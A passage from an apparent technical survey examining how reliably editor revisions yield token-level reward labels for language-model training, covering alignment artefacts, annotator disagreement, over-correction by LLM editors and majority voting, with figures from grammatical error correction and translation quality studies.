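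*CLEME* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) also addresses the problem of counting edits. In its example, an annotator can correct "the technologies were" to "technologies have", which takes two edits, or to "technology has", which takes three. A system earns more credit for the second correction, although both are equally good. *CLEME* merges overlapping edits from all the annotators into chunks and scores each chunk as a whole. When Ye, Li and colleagues drew the chunk boundaries from nine annotators' edits, only 1.6% of a tenth annotator's edits crossed them. Chunks would be a crude basis for token labels, however, because they could mark all of "the technologies were" even if the editor had kept "technologies". They also require several corrections of each sentence.

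The choice of extraction method can change how well a score agrees with human judgement, but no method is best in every case. With ten annotators' corrections as the reference, sentence-level scores from M2 had a correlation of 0.65 with human rankings of the systems, compared with 0.90 for ERRANT and 0.91 for *CLEME*. With the competition's official corrections as the reference, their correlations were nearly equal, at 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 respectively.

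Work from 2025 and 2026 deals with revisions that differ more from their drafts. ERRANT is built for versions with the same sentence boundaries, and *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025) notes that it may produce no result when the boundaries differ. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) describes a fix that joins sentences until it finds a matching pair.

*Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) finds that requiring exact edit boundaries also penalises heavy rewriting. In one example, an annotator shortened "suffer the pain in the entire life" to "suffer their entire life", while a system wrote "suffer pain throughout their life". Across the whole sentence, strict matching accepted only one of the system's four edits. Goto and colleagues instead represent each edit by how it changes a numerical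 encoding of the sentence, and give partial credit to edits with similar effects. On a test that included sentences rewritten by GPT-3.5, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.85 for their method, 0.65 for *CLEME* and 0.51 for ERRANT. Their method did less well on a collection where about a third of the edits changed punctuation.

The size of that numerical change could also be used to weight training labels, so that trivial edits counted for less. But the edit to the British verb would not count for less, because agreement edits such as "have" to "has" averaged 1.23, compared with 1.11 for replacing one noun with another.

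### Missing words

When a draft lacks a word, the edit that adds it corresponds to no token in the draft. Such edits are common. In the two large collections of learner essays that Felice and colleagues analysed, 17% and 20% of the edits only inserted a single word.

Translation quality estimation handles omissions with the gap tags described earlier. In the 2018 *Shared Task*, one BAD tag on a gap stood for any number of words missing there, so a missing article and a missing clause received the same tag. A training program would also have to turn the tag into a penalty on some token. The natural candidate is the word after the gap, because a model writing from left to right went wrong there. In "feeds word into", the student wrote "word" where it needed "a".

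The training methods described so far have no gap tags, but some use the revision to compensate. FIGA raises the probability of "a" after "feeds", which takes probability from the alternatives, including "word". TLCR gives "a" a positive label and leaves "word" neutral. If the editor always makes the correction, a student that omits the article gets 0 for "word" when it could have gotten +1 for "a", while a student that adds an unnecessary word gets −1 for it.

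A method that learned only from bad labels in the draft would not penalise omissions, so it would systematically favour leaving things out. This would add to the tendency to write less that *TLCR* observed when it removed positive rewards.

### Moved words and chance matches

Plain Levenshtein alignment has no operation for moving a word. The 2018 task's organisers turned off move detection in their tool to avoid adding noise to the labels. In the part of the task where people marked phrases directly, they had separate labels for misplaced phrases and missing words, so a reader could tell a misplaced phrase from a wrong one.

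When the program treats a move as a deletion and an insertion, it blames some of the reordered words and not others. Suppose the editor changes "Last week the committee met" to "The committee met last week", and the program ignores capital letters. Moving "last week" takes two deletions and two insertions, while moving "the committee met" takes three of each. The program picks the option with fewer edits, so it marks "last" and "week" as bad.

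In general, suppose a passage of m words swaps places with a neighbouring passage of n words, and no word occurs twice. Keeping one passage intact takes at least twice the smaller of m and n in single-word edits, while replacing every word takes m + n. The shorter passage is therefore blamed, unless the two are equally long, in which case all three options tie, as they did with "quickly left". As a result, the comparison tends to blame short phrases of time, place and manner rather than the long clauses they can precede or follow.

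Levenshtein alignment also favours common words, because it matches as many words as it can. Suppose the editor replaces "the cause of the fault" with "a failure in the pump". Both phrases have "the" as their fourth word, so the program treats that word as unchanged and marks the other four as bad. One accidental match is just noise, but over many rewritten passages "the", "of" and the comma will match by accident far more often than "cause" or "fault", so they will be marked bad less often than they should be. Truly minimal edits leave little room for accidental matches, but FIGA's revisions were much heavier.

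### One choice, several labels

Some corrections require changes in several places. Suppose the student writes "The committee have made up their minds" and the editor changes it to "The committee has made up its mind". The comparison marks "have", "their" and "minds" as bad, though all three follow from one choice, to treat the committee as plural. If the editor always makes this change, *TLCR* gives each word −1, so the total penalty for that choice is three times what it is in "The committee have decided".

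Unlike the first label, the later ones are wrong even by the standards of a reader who insists on "has". Once the student has written "have", the consistent continuation is "their minds", but the label on "their" penalises it in exactly that context. Training could push the student towards "The committee have made up its mind", which is not standard in either dialect. This bias is strongest against choices that affect many later words, such as number, tense and person.

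Xiao, Wang and Lan (2026), in *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs*, propose a way to keep linked edits together. They search a large collection of corrections for edits that tend to occur in the same sentence, and train a classifier to recognise similar pairs. Edits that the classifier links form a group if they are close enough together. They then undo each group in turn in the corrected sentence and use a language model's probabilities to measure how much less fluent the sentence becomes. All the edits in a group, such as the parts of "not only ... but also", receive the same score.

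Xiao and colleagues tested whether these scores ranked necessary corrections above optional improvements. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each edit as one or the other, and its labels agreed well with human experts' on samples in English and Chinese. On human corrections of English essays, the grouped scores reached 86.2 out of 100, compared with 82.8 when the program scored each edit separately. Grouping also did better in Chinese, Spanish and German. A simpler method that grouped edits by grammatical structure got only 74.4 on the English essays, so a poor grouping can be worse than none. With a good grouping, developers could give "have", "their" and "minds" a single shared penalty, although it would still fall on acceptable English.

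### Comparing words by position

Xu and colleagues define the changed part of a response without aligning the draft with the revision. In their notation, a position belongs to the changed part if the two texts have different tokens there. The definition works when the editor replaces one token with another, but fails when it inserts one. In one of their examples, Claude-2 changed "creates data points" to "creates synthetic data points". Taken literally, the definition counts "data" and "points" as changed because the insertion moved each of them one position, and it counts almost everything that follows as changed too. Dahlmeier and Ng criticised Helping Our Own for a similar weakness, because it located edits by counting characters, so one extra space displaced all later edits.

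Xu and colleagues' full loss does not depend on this definition, because a program can average the token rewards of each version without knowing which tokens changed. They need the definition only for a simpler formula, which they get by splitting the averages into changed and unchanged parts and dropping the unchanged part. They present that formula as an approximation for responses of equal length, but an insertion makes the lengths differ unless a deletion balances it. They do not state whether they ran the full loss or the simpler formula.

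Even the simplified formula would do limited damage. After an early insertion, nearly every token counts as changed in both versions. "Data" and "points" then add to the scores of both the revision and the draft, and largely cancel out if the reward model gives them similar rewards in both places. The formula becomes almost the same as the full comparison, so it no longer singles out the edited words, but it does not penalize the others.

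The same definition would do much more harm in a method that labels tokens directly, as *TLCR* does using a proper alignment. After one inserted word, the method would label almost every later token in the draft as bad. Because an insertion affects only the tokens after it, the end of a response would get more false labels than the beginning, however well the student had written that part.

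## Is a changed token a wrong token?

Even a perfect alignment shows only that an editor changed a word, and editors change words for many reasons. The closest test of whether the changed words were wrong comes from translation quality estimation, where researchers have labelled the same machine translations both by comparing them with a post-edited version and by asking people to mark the errors directly.

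### The same sentences, labelled twice

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the HJQE (Human Judgement on Quality Estimation) dataset in *Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*. They started from *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of machine translations with post-edited versions. The labels in MLQE-PE are OK and BAD tags of the kind described earlier, derived from the post-edits.

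Yang and colleagues then hired six translation graduates for English to German and five for English to Chinese to label the same sentences again. These experts saw each source sentence and its machine translation, but neither the post-edit nor the surrounding text. They marked any word, phrase, clause or whole sentence that distorted the meaning of the source or broke the grammar of the target language. They were told to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. Two people labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, another two labelled it, and so on until a pair agreed. Another translator for each language checked a sample of 400 sentences to make sure accuracy was above 98%.

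The training set has 7,000 sentences for each pair of languages:

| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the machine translations | 112,342 | 120,015 |
| BAD because an editor changed them | 31,621 (28.15%) | 65,204 (54.33%) |
| BAD because experts marked them | 10,804 (9.62%) | 19,952 (16.62%) |
| Largest share of edit-derived BAD labels that experts could endorse | 34% | 31% |

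The last row follows from the counts alone. Experts endorse an edit-derived label when they marked the same word, so they cannot endorse more labels than words they marked. If the editor had changed all the words they marked, they would have endorsed 10,804 of 31,621 labels (34%) for German and 19,952 of 65,204 (31%) for Chinese. Therefore, at least 65% of the German BAD labels and 69% of the Chinese ones fell on words that the experts accepted.

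Whole sentences show the same pattern. In validation sets of 1,000 sentences each, the experts found no errors in 468 of the German translations and 499 of the Chinese ones. The edit-derived labels marked at least one word as BAD in all but 78 German sentences and 5 Chinese ones. So in at least 390 German sentences and 494 Chinese ones, a training program would have penalised words in translations the experts considered error-free.

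### Why the two sets of labels differ

One of the two reasons Yang and colleagues give is optional rewording. In their example, the machine's Chinese sentence means "I am so happy to be asked to speak here", and the editor's version means "Being invited to talk here makes me so happy". The editor chose different words and moved a clause without changing the overall meaning, but the comparison marked several words as BAD.

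The other reason is fragmentation. In one sentence, the machine described a man "impaled on hooks" as "bumped on the hook". The experts marked the whole clause, but the comparison matched the small words that appear in both versions and so broke the mistake into pieces. Fragmentation makes edit-derived labels mark too few words BAD, so it can't explain why the experts marked so many fewer. But it means the experts marked some words that the editor had kept, so the true share of labels they endorsed is below 34% and 31%.

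These figures also depend on the experts' instructions. A reader who objected to clumsy synonyms would have marked more words, and requiring two people to agree may have favoured the most obvious errors.

A second comparison used different rules and found a smaller gap. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, asked three annotators to rate each translation and highlight the words that justified any rating below perfect. A word counted as an error if most of them highlighted it. For Romanian to English, 13% of the words counted as errors, while the edit-derived labels for the same test set marked 22%. For Estonian to English, the figures were 18% and 26%. By the same reasoning, the annotators could have endorsed at most about 60% of the Romanian labels and 70% of the Estonian ones.

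One of their examples shows how much of the gap can come from the comparison algorithm. The machine wrote "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and the editor changed this to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", and two also highlighted "Austria" and "in". The edit-derived labels marked every word as an error because the comparison did not recognise moved words. This example is also a tie of the kind described in the previous section, since replacing everything except the full stop takes 12 operations, and so does an alignment that keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing".

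Measuring how much the editors themselves contribute requires judging their edits one by one. For *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) asked 33 translation students to correct a short machine-translated text in Finnish. They told the students to use as much of the machine's wording as possible and to change sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. The researchers checked the alignments by hand and judged whether meaning or grammar required each edit. When the text came from a neural translation system, 60% of the edits were correct and necessary, 35% were correct but unnecessary, and the rest were wrong. When it came from an older rule-based system, 61% were correct but unnecessary.

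Some kinds of edit were much less reliable than others. In a pilot with five of the students, Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, judged 80% of word-order changes and 70% of deletions to be unnecessary. Most of the deletions removed pronouns that are optional in Finnish. The student who changed the fewest words had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, but also accounted for more than half of the group's missed errors.

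Asking people to correct a translation seems to encourage unnecessary changes. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, most of them translation students, work on German machine translations of TED talks. Each person marked the wrong words in some sentences and corrected other sentences. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They left 26.2% of sentences unmarked in the marking task, but only 0.29% unedited in the correction task (three sentences in over a thousand). Some of the extra changes were needed, because the annotators had no way to mark a missing word or a problem with word order. But the translations were of similar quality in both tasks, and Kreutzer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to over-editing. In one case, an annotator changed the German for "It was" to the German for "It was a matter of" in a sentence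 about a dense forest.

The annotators agreed less about how much of a sentence was wrong when they marked words than when they corrected them. Their agreement was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' marks in HJQE are therefore an imperfect guide to errors, though still a better one than edits.

### Filtering out harmless edits

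If many BAD labels come from harmless rewording, a program might be able to find and remove them. Yang and colleagues tried this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their program replaces each phrase labelled BAD with the corresponding phrase from the corrected version and measures how much the sentence's perplexity changes. If the change is less than 1, the program changes the label back to OK. In the example about speaking, replacing the Chinese word for "speak" with the one for "talk" raised perplexity from 20.91 to 21.38, so the label on "speak" went back to OK. Replacing "asked" with "invited" changed perplexity by 10.89, so "asked" stayed BAD.

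The filter made a small difference. Yang and colleagues created a large set of artificial labels by comparing machine translations with independent human translations, which stood in for post-edits. They trained an error-finding model on these labels and then on the experts' marks. They scored its predictions with a correlation coefficient, on which 100 means perfect agreement with the experts and 0 means chance:

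| Training before the experts' marks | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 38.6 |
| Unfiltered labels | 24.8 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| Labels for whole grammatical phrases | 27.7 | 41.3 |

The unfiltered labels made results slightly worse in German and barely improved them in Chinese. The last method in the table also uses perplexity, but it ignores the original labels and tests each grammatical phrase, which addresses fragmentation too.

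But perplexity measures how predictable a wording is, and predictable wording isn't always correct. A language model trained mostly on American text would give "The committee has decided" a much lower perplexity than "The committee have decided", so the filter would keep the BAD label on "have". The filter also ignores whether an edit raises or lowers perplexity, so a label survives even if the edit made the sentence much less predictable. Yang and colleagues report that the scores sometimes conflicted with human judgement.

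The same study hints at what a reward model would learn from unfiltered labels. An error-finding model trained on the edit-derived labels for Chinese scored 46.8 at predicting which words an editor would change, but only 22.5 at predicting which words the experts would mark. A model trained on the experts' marks scored 45.8 at predicting those marks. A token-level reward model such as *TLCR*'s also learns from edit-derived labels, so it may well become better at predicting edits than at finding errors.

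### Minimal edits, fluency edits and over-correction

The editors in these studies were people, but evidence about model editors comes mainly from grammatical error correction. In that field, fluency editing aims to make text read as if a native speaker wrote it, so only minimal edits are meant to mark errors (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025, *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*).

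Language models are good at fluency editing, but they tend to do it even when asked for minimal edits. Researchers call this over-correction and usually detect it by comparing a model's edits with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match an annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the model also made. An over-correcting model has high recall and low precision.

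Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of English text. Its recall was between 60% and 62% in all three. Its precision was 66% in the collection that needed the most correction, 52% in a set of essays with fewer errors, and 20% in web text with the fewest. Two other open models showed the same decline in precision.

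The fraction of changed words that were actually wrong depends on how many errors the draft contains. Suppose an editor changes 80% of the wrong words in a draft and 5% of the acceptable ones. If 10% of the words are wrong, then 8% of all words are wrong and changed, while 4.5% are acceptable and changed, so 64% of the changed words were wrong. If only 2% of the words are wrong, that share falls to 25%, because an equally careful editor has fewer errors to find and more acceptable words to change. Labels derived from edits will become less reliable as the student model improves, unless the editor also starts changing a smaller share of acceptable words. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found a related effect when people and a language model each revised the same translations. Their agreement was 67.4% on weaker translations but only 23.9% on high-quality ones.

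When a model's edits have low precision, some of the unmatched edits may still be valid corrections that the annotators did not happen to choose, and others may fix errors that the annotators missed. Staruch and colleagues discovered this by accident when they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to repair only the spacing in corrected learner essays. It also changed the wording or punctuation in 6.5% of the sentences in one collection. The researchers judged 81% of these changes to be essential corrections of mistakes that human annotators had left in the text, 3% to be optional and 13% to be erroneous. They could not assess the rest.

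Newer models still over-correct when given a plain instruction. Karpo and Chernodub also tested commercial models from 2026 with the two instructions described earlier, one plain and one asking for minimal edits. With the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 had 58% precision and 51% recall on a set of learner essays. The minimal-edits instruction raised its precision to 70% but lowered its recall to 31%.

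### Making an editor more restrained

Developers can train an editor to leave acceptable text alone. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on corrected essays. When every training sentence contained an error, the model's precision was 61% and its recall was 59%. They then added sentences that needed no correction and paired each corrected sentence with itself, which gave the model many examples where it should change nothing. Precision rose to 71%, but recall fell to 53%.

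In another experiment, they finished the training with correct sentences only. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. Across the rates they tried, precision rose from 66% to 80% while recall fell from 58% to 25%. With an intermediate rate, a larger version of Gemma 2 reached 82% precision and 67% recall on a separate test set. Its F0.5, a combined score that weights precision more than recall, was 78.7.

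Karpo and Chernodub came close to that result without any fine-tuning. On the same test set, Gemini 3.1-Pro had a precision of 53% with a plain instruction. Precision rose to 74% when they added a request for minimal edits, eight examples and a list of error types, and gave the model 15 sentences at a time. They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite the prompt step by step, keeping only changes that improved the score on a development set. The final prompt listed in plain language what to fix and what to leave alone, and included an example that needed no edit. It raised precision to 82% and F0.5 to 78.3.

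A prompt that limits one model's edits can lead another model to make very few. With the prompt written for Google's Gemini models, Qwen3-8B made only 7% of the annotators' corrections on the development set.

An editor model also makes fewer changes when it is given several sentences at once. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the model then has less attention for stylistic changes, but they did not test this explanation. With five sentences in each prompt instead of one, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 58% to 61% and its recall stayed at about 30%. At 120 sentences per prompt, however, the model left 81% of sentences untouched, up from 44% with one per prompt. Human annotators had corrected about two-thirds of the sentences in that collection, so the model must have left nearly half of the collection untouched despite errors in those sentences.

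Another option is to let the editor over-correct and remove the excess edits later. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) deliberately provoked over-correction, which raised recall for missing, unnecessary and wrong words, and then trimmed the result. Goto and colleagues keep only the edits that recur across several attempts by the same model.

Most of these methods learn what "minimal" means from the decisions of people who annotated English learners' essays. They should help an editor recognise a missing article, but may not help it decide which parts of a medical explanation to leave alone. Most of them also trade recall for precision, as described earlier.

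### What a penalty teaches

Even so, optional edits may be useful for training. A correct sentence can still have a better version, and a developer may want the student to write it. Preference training has always worked this way, since the losing response in a pair need not contain a mistake. Xu and colleagues asked their editor for a "more helpful response", not a list of errors. If most readers would prefer "invited" to "asked", a student that learns to write "invited" has improved.

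The experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues supports this defence. They used the corrections and the markings to train the translation system that had produced the drafts. Despite the over-editing, the corrections worked about as well as the markings. Both raised the system's score for similarity to human translations from 23.9 to 24.6. Raters judged the translations at least as good as the original system's in 65% of cases after training on corrections and 64% after training on markings.

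But the system learned from the corrections by imitating the full corrected sentences, with no penalty on the words the editors had replaced. Only words that people had directly marked as wrong received a negative weight. So the experiment supports using a revision as a good example, but it doesn't support treating every replaced word as wrong. FIGA's results fit this reading, since most of its gain came from the words the editor added.

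The defence also assumes that other people would share the editor's preference, but they may not. *QE4PE* (2025) found that quality ratings for machine translations and for their post-edited versions had similar distributions, which suggests that many edits made little difference to the raters. *MLQE-PE* includes a translation that received a high rating even though its editor had changed it substantially.

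Penalizing a word the editor replaces affects how the student ranks it against the replacement, and also how the student ranks both words against everything else it might write. Suppose that after "The committee", the student gives "have" a probability of 60%, "has" 35%, and various ungrammatical words 5% in total. The editor always changes "have" to "has", and the training rule gives −1 to any word the editor replaces and 0 to all others. Basic reinforcement learning makes a token more likely if its reward is above the average for the student's current choices, and less likely if it is below.

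Ungrammatical words that the editor misses get a reward of 0, the same as "has". The average reward is 0.6 × −1, or −0.6, so both are 0.6 above average and training makes both more likely. Ungrammatical words that the editor catches get −1, the same as "have", so the acceptable British verb is penalized as much as the errors the editor catches and more than those it misses. Missed errors could be common, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed to make 69% of the annotators' corrections when told to edit minimally.

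Adding a reward of +1 for "has" does not solve the problem, because the average rises only to −0.25 and the missed errors, at 0, are still above it. If developers keep the reward for "has" and drop the penalty for "have", the average becomes 0.35. "Have" and the missed errors are then equally far below the average, so the student learns to prefer "has" without learning that "have" is worse than the missed errors. However, the student learns nothing from deletions under this rule, because there is no replacement word to reward. The student in *TLCR* also padded its responses when it could receive only positive rewards.

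## What happens when several corrections are valid?

Even when a draft contains a real error, its labels can depend on which correction the editor chooses. A learner of English wrote, "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator changed "especially to people" to "especially true for people", and another changed it to "especially relevant to people". The first correction replaces "to", which marks that word as bad. The second only inserts a word, so it marks nothing in the draft as bad. A developer who collects only one revision gets one of these results, with no sign that the other was possible.

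### How many corrections does a sentence have?

*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) estimated how many different corrections people would write for the same sentence. Crowd workers wrote 50 corrections for each of 52 sentences of at most 15 words, with instructions to correct only when necessary, and not for style. No sample of this size could contain every version, so Choshen and Abend estimated the rest with a statistical method designed to count undiscovered variants of a gene.

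| Corrections that at least this share of people would write | Average number per sentence | Share of all corrections they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any share | 1,351 | 100% |

The total of 1,351 is an extrapolation and includes some mistakes. But when Choshen and Abend had other annotators check the collected corrections, the annotators judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time.

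Different valid corrections of a draft often produce different edit-derived labels, even though these labels depend only on which words change. Choshen and Abend imagined a perfect corrector that always writes a valid correction and picks each one as often as people do. They found that its correction changed exactly the same words as at least one of ten human corrections only 54% of the time.

This variety also distorts the scores developers use to choose an editor model. With two human references per sentence, a perfect corrector would get an F0.5 of only 0.42 out of 1. Two real systems scored higher by making a few well-chosen changes.

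Choshen and Abend explain why such scores reward caution. Suppose an editor is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 70% chance of finding a valid correction, but the references contain that correction only 25% of the time. Changing the phrase has a 17.5% chance of earning credit (0.7 × 0.25). Leaving it alone has a 20% chance, because it earns credit if the phrase was right, so the editor scores better by leaving a phrase that is probably wrong.

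If an error has one obvious fix, the references might contain that fix 90% of the time, which raises the chance of credit to 63%. An editor tuned on these scores would therefore learn to fix articles and verb endings, as in the change from "have" to "has", but leave badly chosen words alone. Choshen and Abend found this pattern in existing systems, although they could not show that the scores had caused it.

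An editor's preference among valid corrections also affects the rewards. Suppose the student often writes "this books". An editor that always changes the noun gives "books" a *TLCR* reward of −1 and "this" a reward of 0. An editor that always changes "this" to "these" reverses these rewards. If an editor makes each change half the time, both words get a smaller penalty. All three editors' corrections are valid, but the second editor teaches the student to avoid "this" even though the student could still have written "this book".

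### Ten people, ten corrections

The crowd workers in that experiment had little training, but experienced annotators differ too. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, compared ten native British English speakers' corrections of the same 50 student essays. Many of the annotators had a background in teaching, proofreading or linguistics, and all had instructions to mark the smallest faulty stretch of text. One made 5,560 edits and another 2,391.

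Ten annotators corrected a student's sentence that contained "To put it in the nutshell" and "the genetic testing result", and no two corrected the whole sentence the same way. Nine changed or removed "the" before "nutshell". Five left "testing result" alone, while the others wrote "test results", "testing results" or "test result". A developer who hired one of the ten would almost certainly learn that "the" was wrong, but the label on "testing" would depend on whom they hired.

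Bryant and Ng then scored each person's edits as if they came from a correction system. Against one other person's edits, the average F0.5 was 45.9 out of 100. When each sentence was scored against the best match among nine people's edits, the average rose to 72.6. Scores were much higher for errors with few possible fixes. Against nine people's edits, noun number and subject–verb agreement both came close to 90, while word choice and word order scored far lower. Even so, people differed in how many edits they made to subject–verb agreement, from 95 to 162.

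Two annotators' edits can overlap very little even when both sets are valid. A better test of agreement than overlap is to give one annotator's corrected sentences to another and count how many the second leaves unchanged. In *ErAConD* (2021), a collection of corrected conversations, only 35% of one annotator's edits matched the other's, but when annotators reviewed each other's corrections, they accepted 95.9% of the sentences. Most of the disagreement was therefore between corrections that both would accept.

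Other collections show more real disagreement. In *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022), second annotators accepted 83% of corrected sentences on average. In *UA-GEC* (2021), a Ukrainian collection, one editor left 64% of the other's corrected sentences unchanged, and the other left 75%. Some of their changes to the rest probably fixed errors that the first editor had missed, while others may have been matters of taste.

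*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of a language model's corrections were acceptable even though they differed from the human reference. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on corrected essays and examined 1,730 of these differing corrections. Two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared each one with the reference, and two people decided only the cases where the models disagreed.

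| Verdict | All cases | Cases the models decided | Cases people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's correction preferred | 35.61% | 48% | 13% |
| Equally valid | 38.15% | 21% | 69% |
| Reference preferred | 26.24% | 31% | 18% |

The last two columns follow from the percentages that Labib and colleagues report. GPT-4o's lead over the reference came entirely from cases that the models decided. The people mostly chose "equally valid", but they saw only the cases on which the models had split, which were probably the close ones. A scorer that counts every mismatch as a mistake would have been wrong about nearly three-quarters of these corrections.

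Like the results from Kreutzer and colleagues, these verdicts support imitating revisions more than they support penalising every replaced word.

### Which words need changing at all?

Translators also disagree about which words to change. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared professional translators who had corrected the same machine translations from English. Six worked in Italian and six in Dutch. The Italian editors changed between 6% and 22% of the tokens, and the Dutch editors between 7% and 34%.

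Sarti and colleagues measured how well the editors agreed by treating the tokens one person changed as a prediction of the tokens another changed. The average F1, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guesses could reach 0.27 at best.

Editors disagree partly about how much to change. If one editor changes 6% of the tokens and another changes 22%, their agreement score can't exceed 0.43, even if the second editor changes every token the first one does. But if every pair of editors overlapped as fully as their totals allowed, the average score would be about 0.7 in both languages. The actual averages were 0.39 for Italian and 0.43 for Dutch, so the editors also disagreed about where the problems were.

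In one example, the English source was a question about why people "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps", and the machine translated the idiom into Italian as making one extra jump. One editor replaced this with an Italian idiom about somersaults, and another with a phrase about further, superfluous steps. A third also changed "people" to "iPhone users", which marked "people" as bad even though other editors had kept it.

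These translations come from *QE4PE*, a study in which some editors saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights could have affected how much they edited, since Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. Sarti and colleagues used only the editors who saw no highlights, so the highlights did not cause the disagreement. The software might have contributed, since half of these editors used their preferred tools and the other half used a plain interface built for the study.

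### Attempts, editors and groups

Two revisions of the same draft can differ because one editor is inconsistent, because two editors have different preferences, or because the editors belong to groups with different norms. A single edit looks the same in all three cases, but developers need different data to detect each cause.

People judge corrections fairly consistently, but they agree less with each other than with themselves. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024), three native speakers judged corrected sentences, some of them more than once. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with their own earlier judgements averaged 0.61 when they judged individual edits and 0.71 when they ranked whole sentences. Agreement between different people was 0.28 and 0.41 respectively. The participants judged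 corrections rather than writing them, but the gap suggests that much of the variation between editors is more than momentary indecision.

Suppose an editor model changes "The committee have decided" in 60% of its attempts. A single edit makes "have" look either wrong or acceptable, but more attempts are enough to reveal that this one editor is inconsistent. Over many similar drafts, *TLCR*'s reward for "have" would settle at −0.43, which reflects how often the editor changes it.

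Several drafts from one editor can't reveal differences between editors. Suppose three out of ten British editors always write "has" because they think of a committee as a single body, and the other seven always keep "have". A developer who hires one of the three gets a reward of −1 for "have", and a developer who hires one of the seven gets 0. Collecting more drafts from the same editor only makes the result look more certain. Bryant and Ng report a similar disagreement among their annotators, all of whom were British. In a sentence that began "Social media has been playing", six changed the verb to "plays" and one to "play".

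If 90% of American editors changed "have" but only 5% of British ones did, the reward would be −0.82 with American editors and −0.03 with British ones. Mixing them in equal numbers would give −0.31, which is too weak a penalty for an American house style and an unjustified one for British readers. With nine American editors for every British one, the reward would fall to −0.69, even though each group still changes the verb at the same rate. Hiring more editors does not fix this unless the developer also records which norm each one follows.

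### Voting among one model's attempts

Asking the same model several times and keeping only the edits that recur is one reply to the problem of variation. Goto and colleagues took eight corrections of each sentence from one model and extracted the edits with ERRANT. They kept an edit only if it appeared in enough of the eight, and they chose that threshold separately for each collection of text. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two English collections were:

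| Text | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text with few errors | One correction | 20% | 62% |
| | Edits in all eight | 38% | 33% |
| Learner essays | One correction | 52% | 62% |
| | Edits in at least six of eight | 67% | 52% |

Voting made the edits more reliable, but the model missed more errors. Edits that appeared more often were more likely to match a human annotator's. Part of the benefit came from removing stray text the model had added after its corrections. On text that needed many corrections, voting often lowered the combined score, F0.5. For German learner essays, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.5 to 48.7.

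Voting is a reasonable way to remove accidental edits, but it reinforces the edits a model usually makes. Suppose a developer keeps any edit that appears in at least five of eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, an edit that the model makes 20% of the time survives about 1% of votes, one that it makes 70% of the time survives 81%, and one that it makes 90% of the time survives more than 99%. The vote keeps the model's usual choice and removes most of the variation. If the model usually changes "have" to "has", the filtered labels will penalise "have" more consistently than the unfiltered ones.

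An example from Goto and colleagues shows how a dialect preference can survive voting. A learner had written "when the semester start" and later "travelling". Llama correctly changed "start" to "starts", but it also changed "travelling" to "traveling", although the human annotator had kept the British spelling. The spelling change was kept when edits needed four votes out of eight and dropped when they needed seven.

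A stricter threshold removes more of these preferences, but it also removes valid corrections that compete with each other. Suppose four attempts change "this books" to "this book" and the other four change it to "these books". A threshold of five removes both corrections and leaves the error in place. A threshold of four keeps both edits, and applying them together gives "these book".

Errors with many valid fixes are the most likely to lose votes this way. A badly chosen word might get a different replacement in every attempt, so no single edit reaches the threshold, even though the model changed the word all eight times. "Have" has one obvious replacement, so its votes go to the same edit. A developer could avoid part of this problem by counting how often each draft word changes, whatever replaces it, though that count would still reflect only one model's judgement.

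Votes from several models would be more informative if the models made different mistakes. Labib and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, but found no significant improvement over GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o and Llama tended to do well on the same types of error, with a correlation of 0.947 between their correction rates by type. That is partly expected, since both had trained on the same corrected essays. Their agreement is weak evidence that a reader from another tradition would make the same edit.

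### Counting people who would change a word

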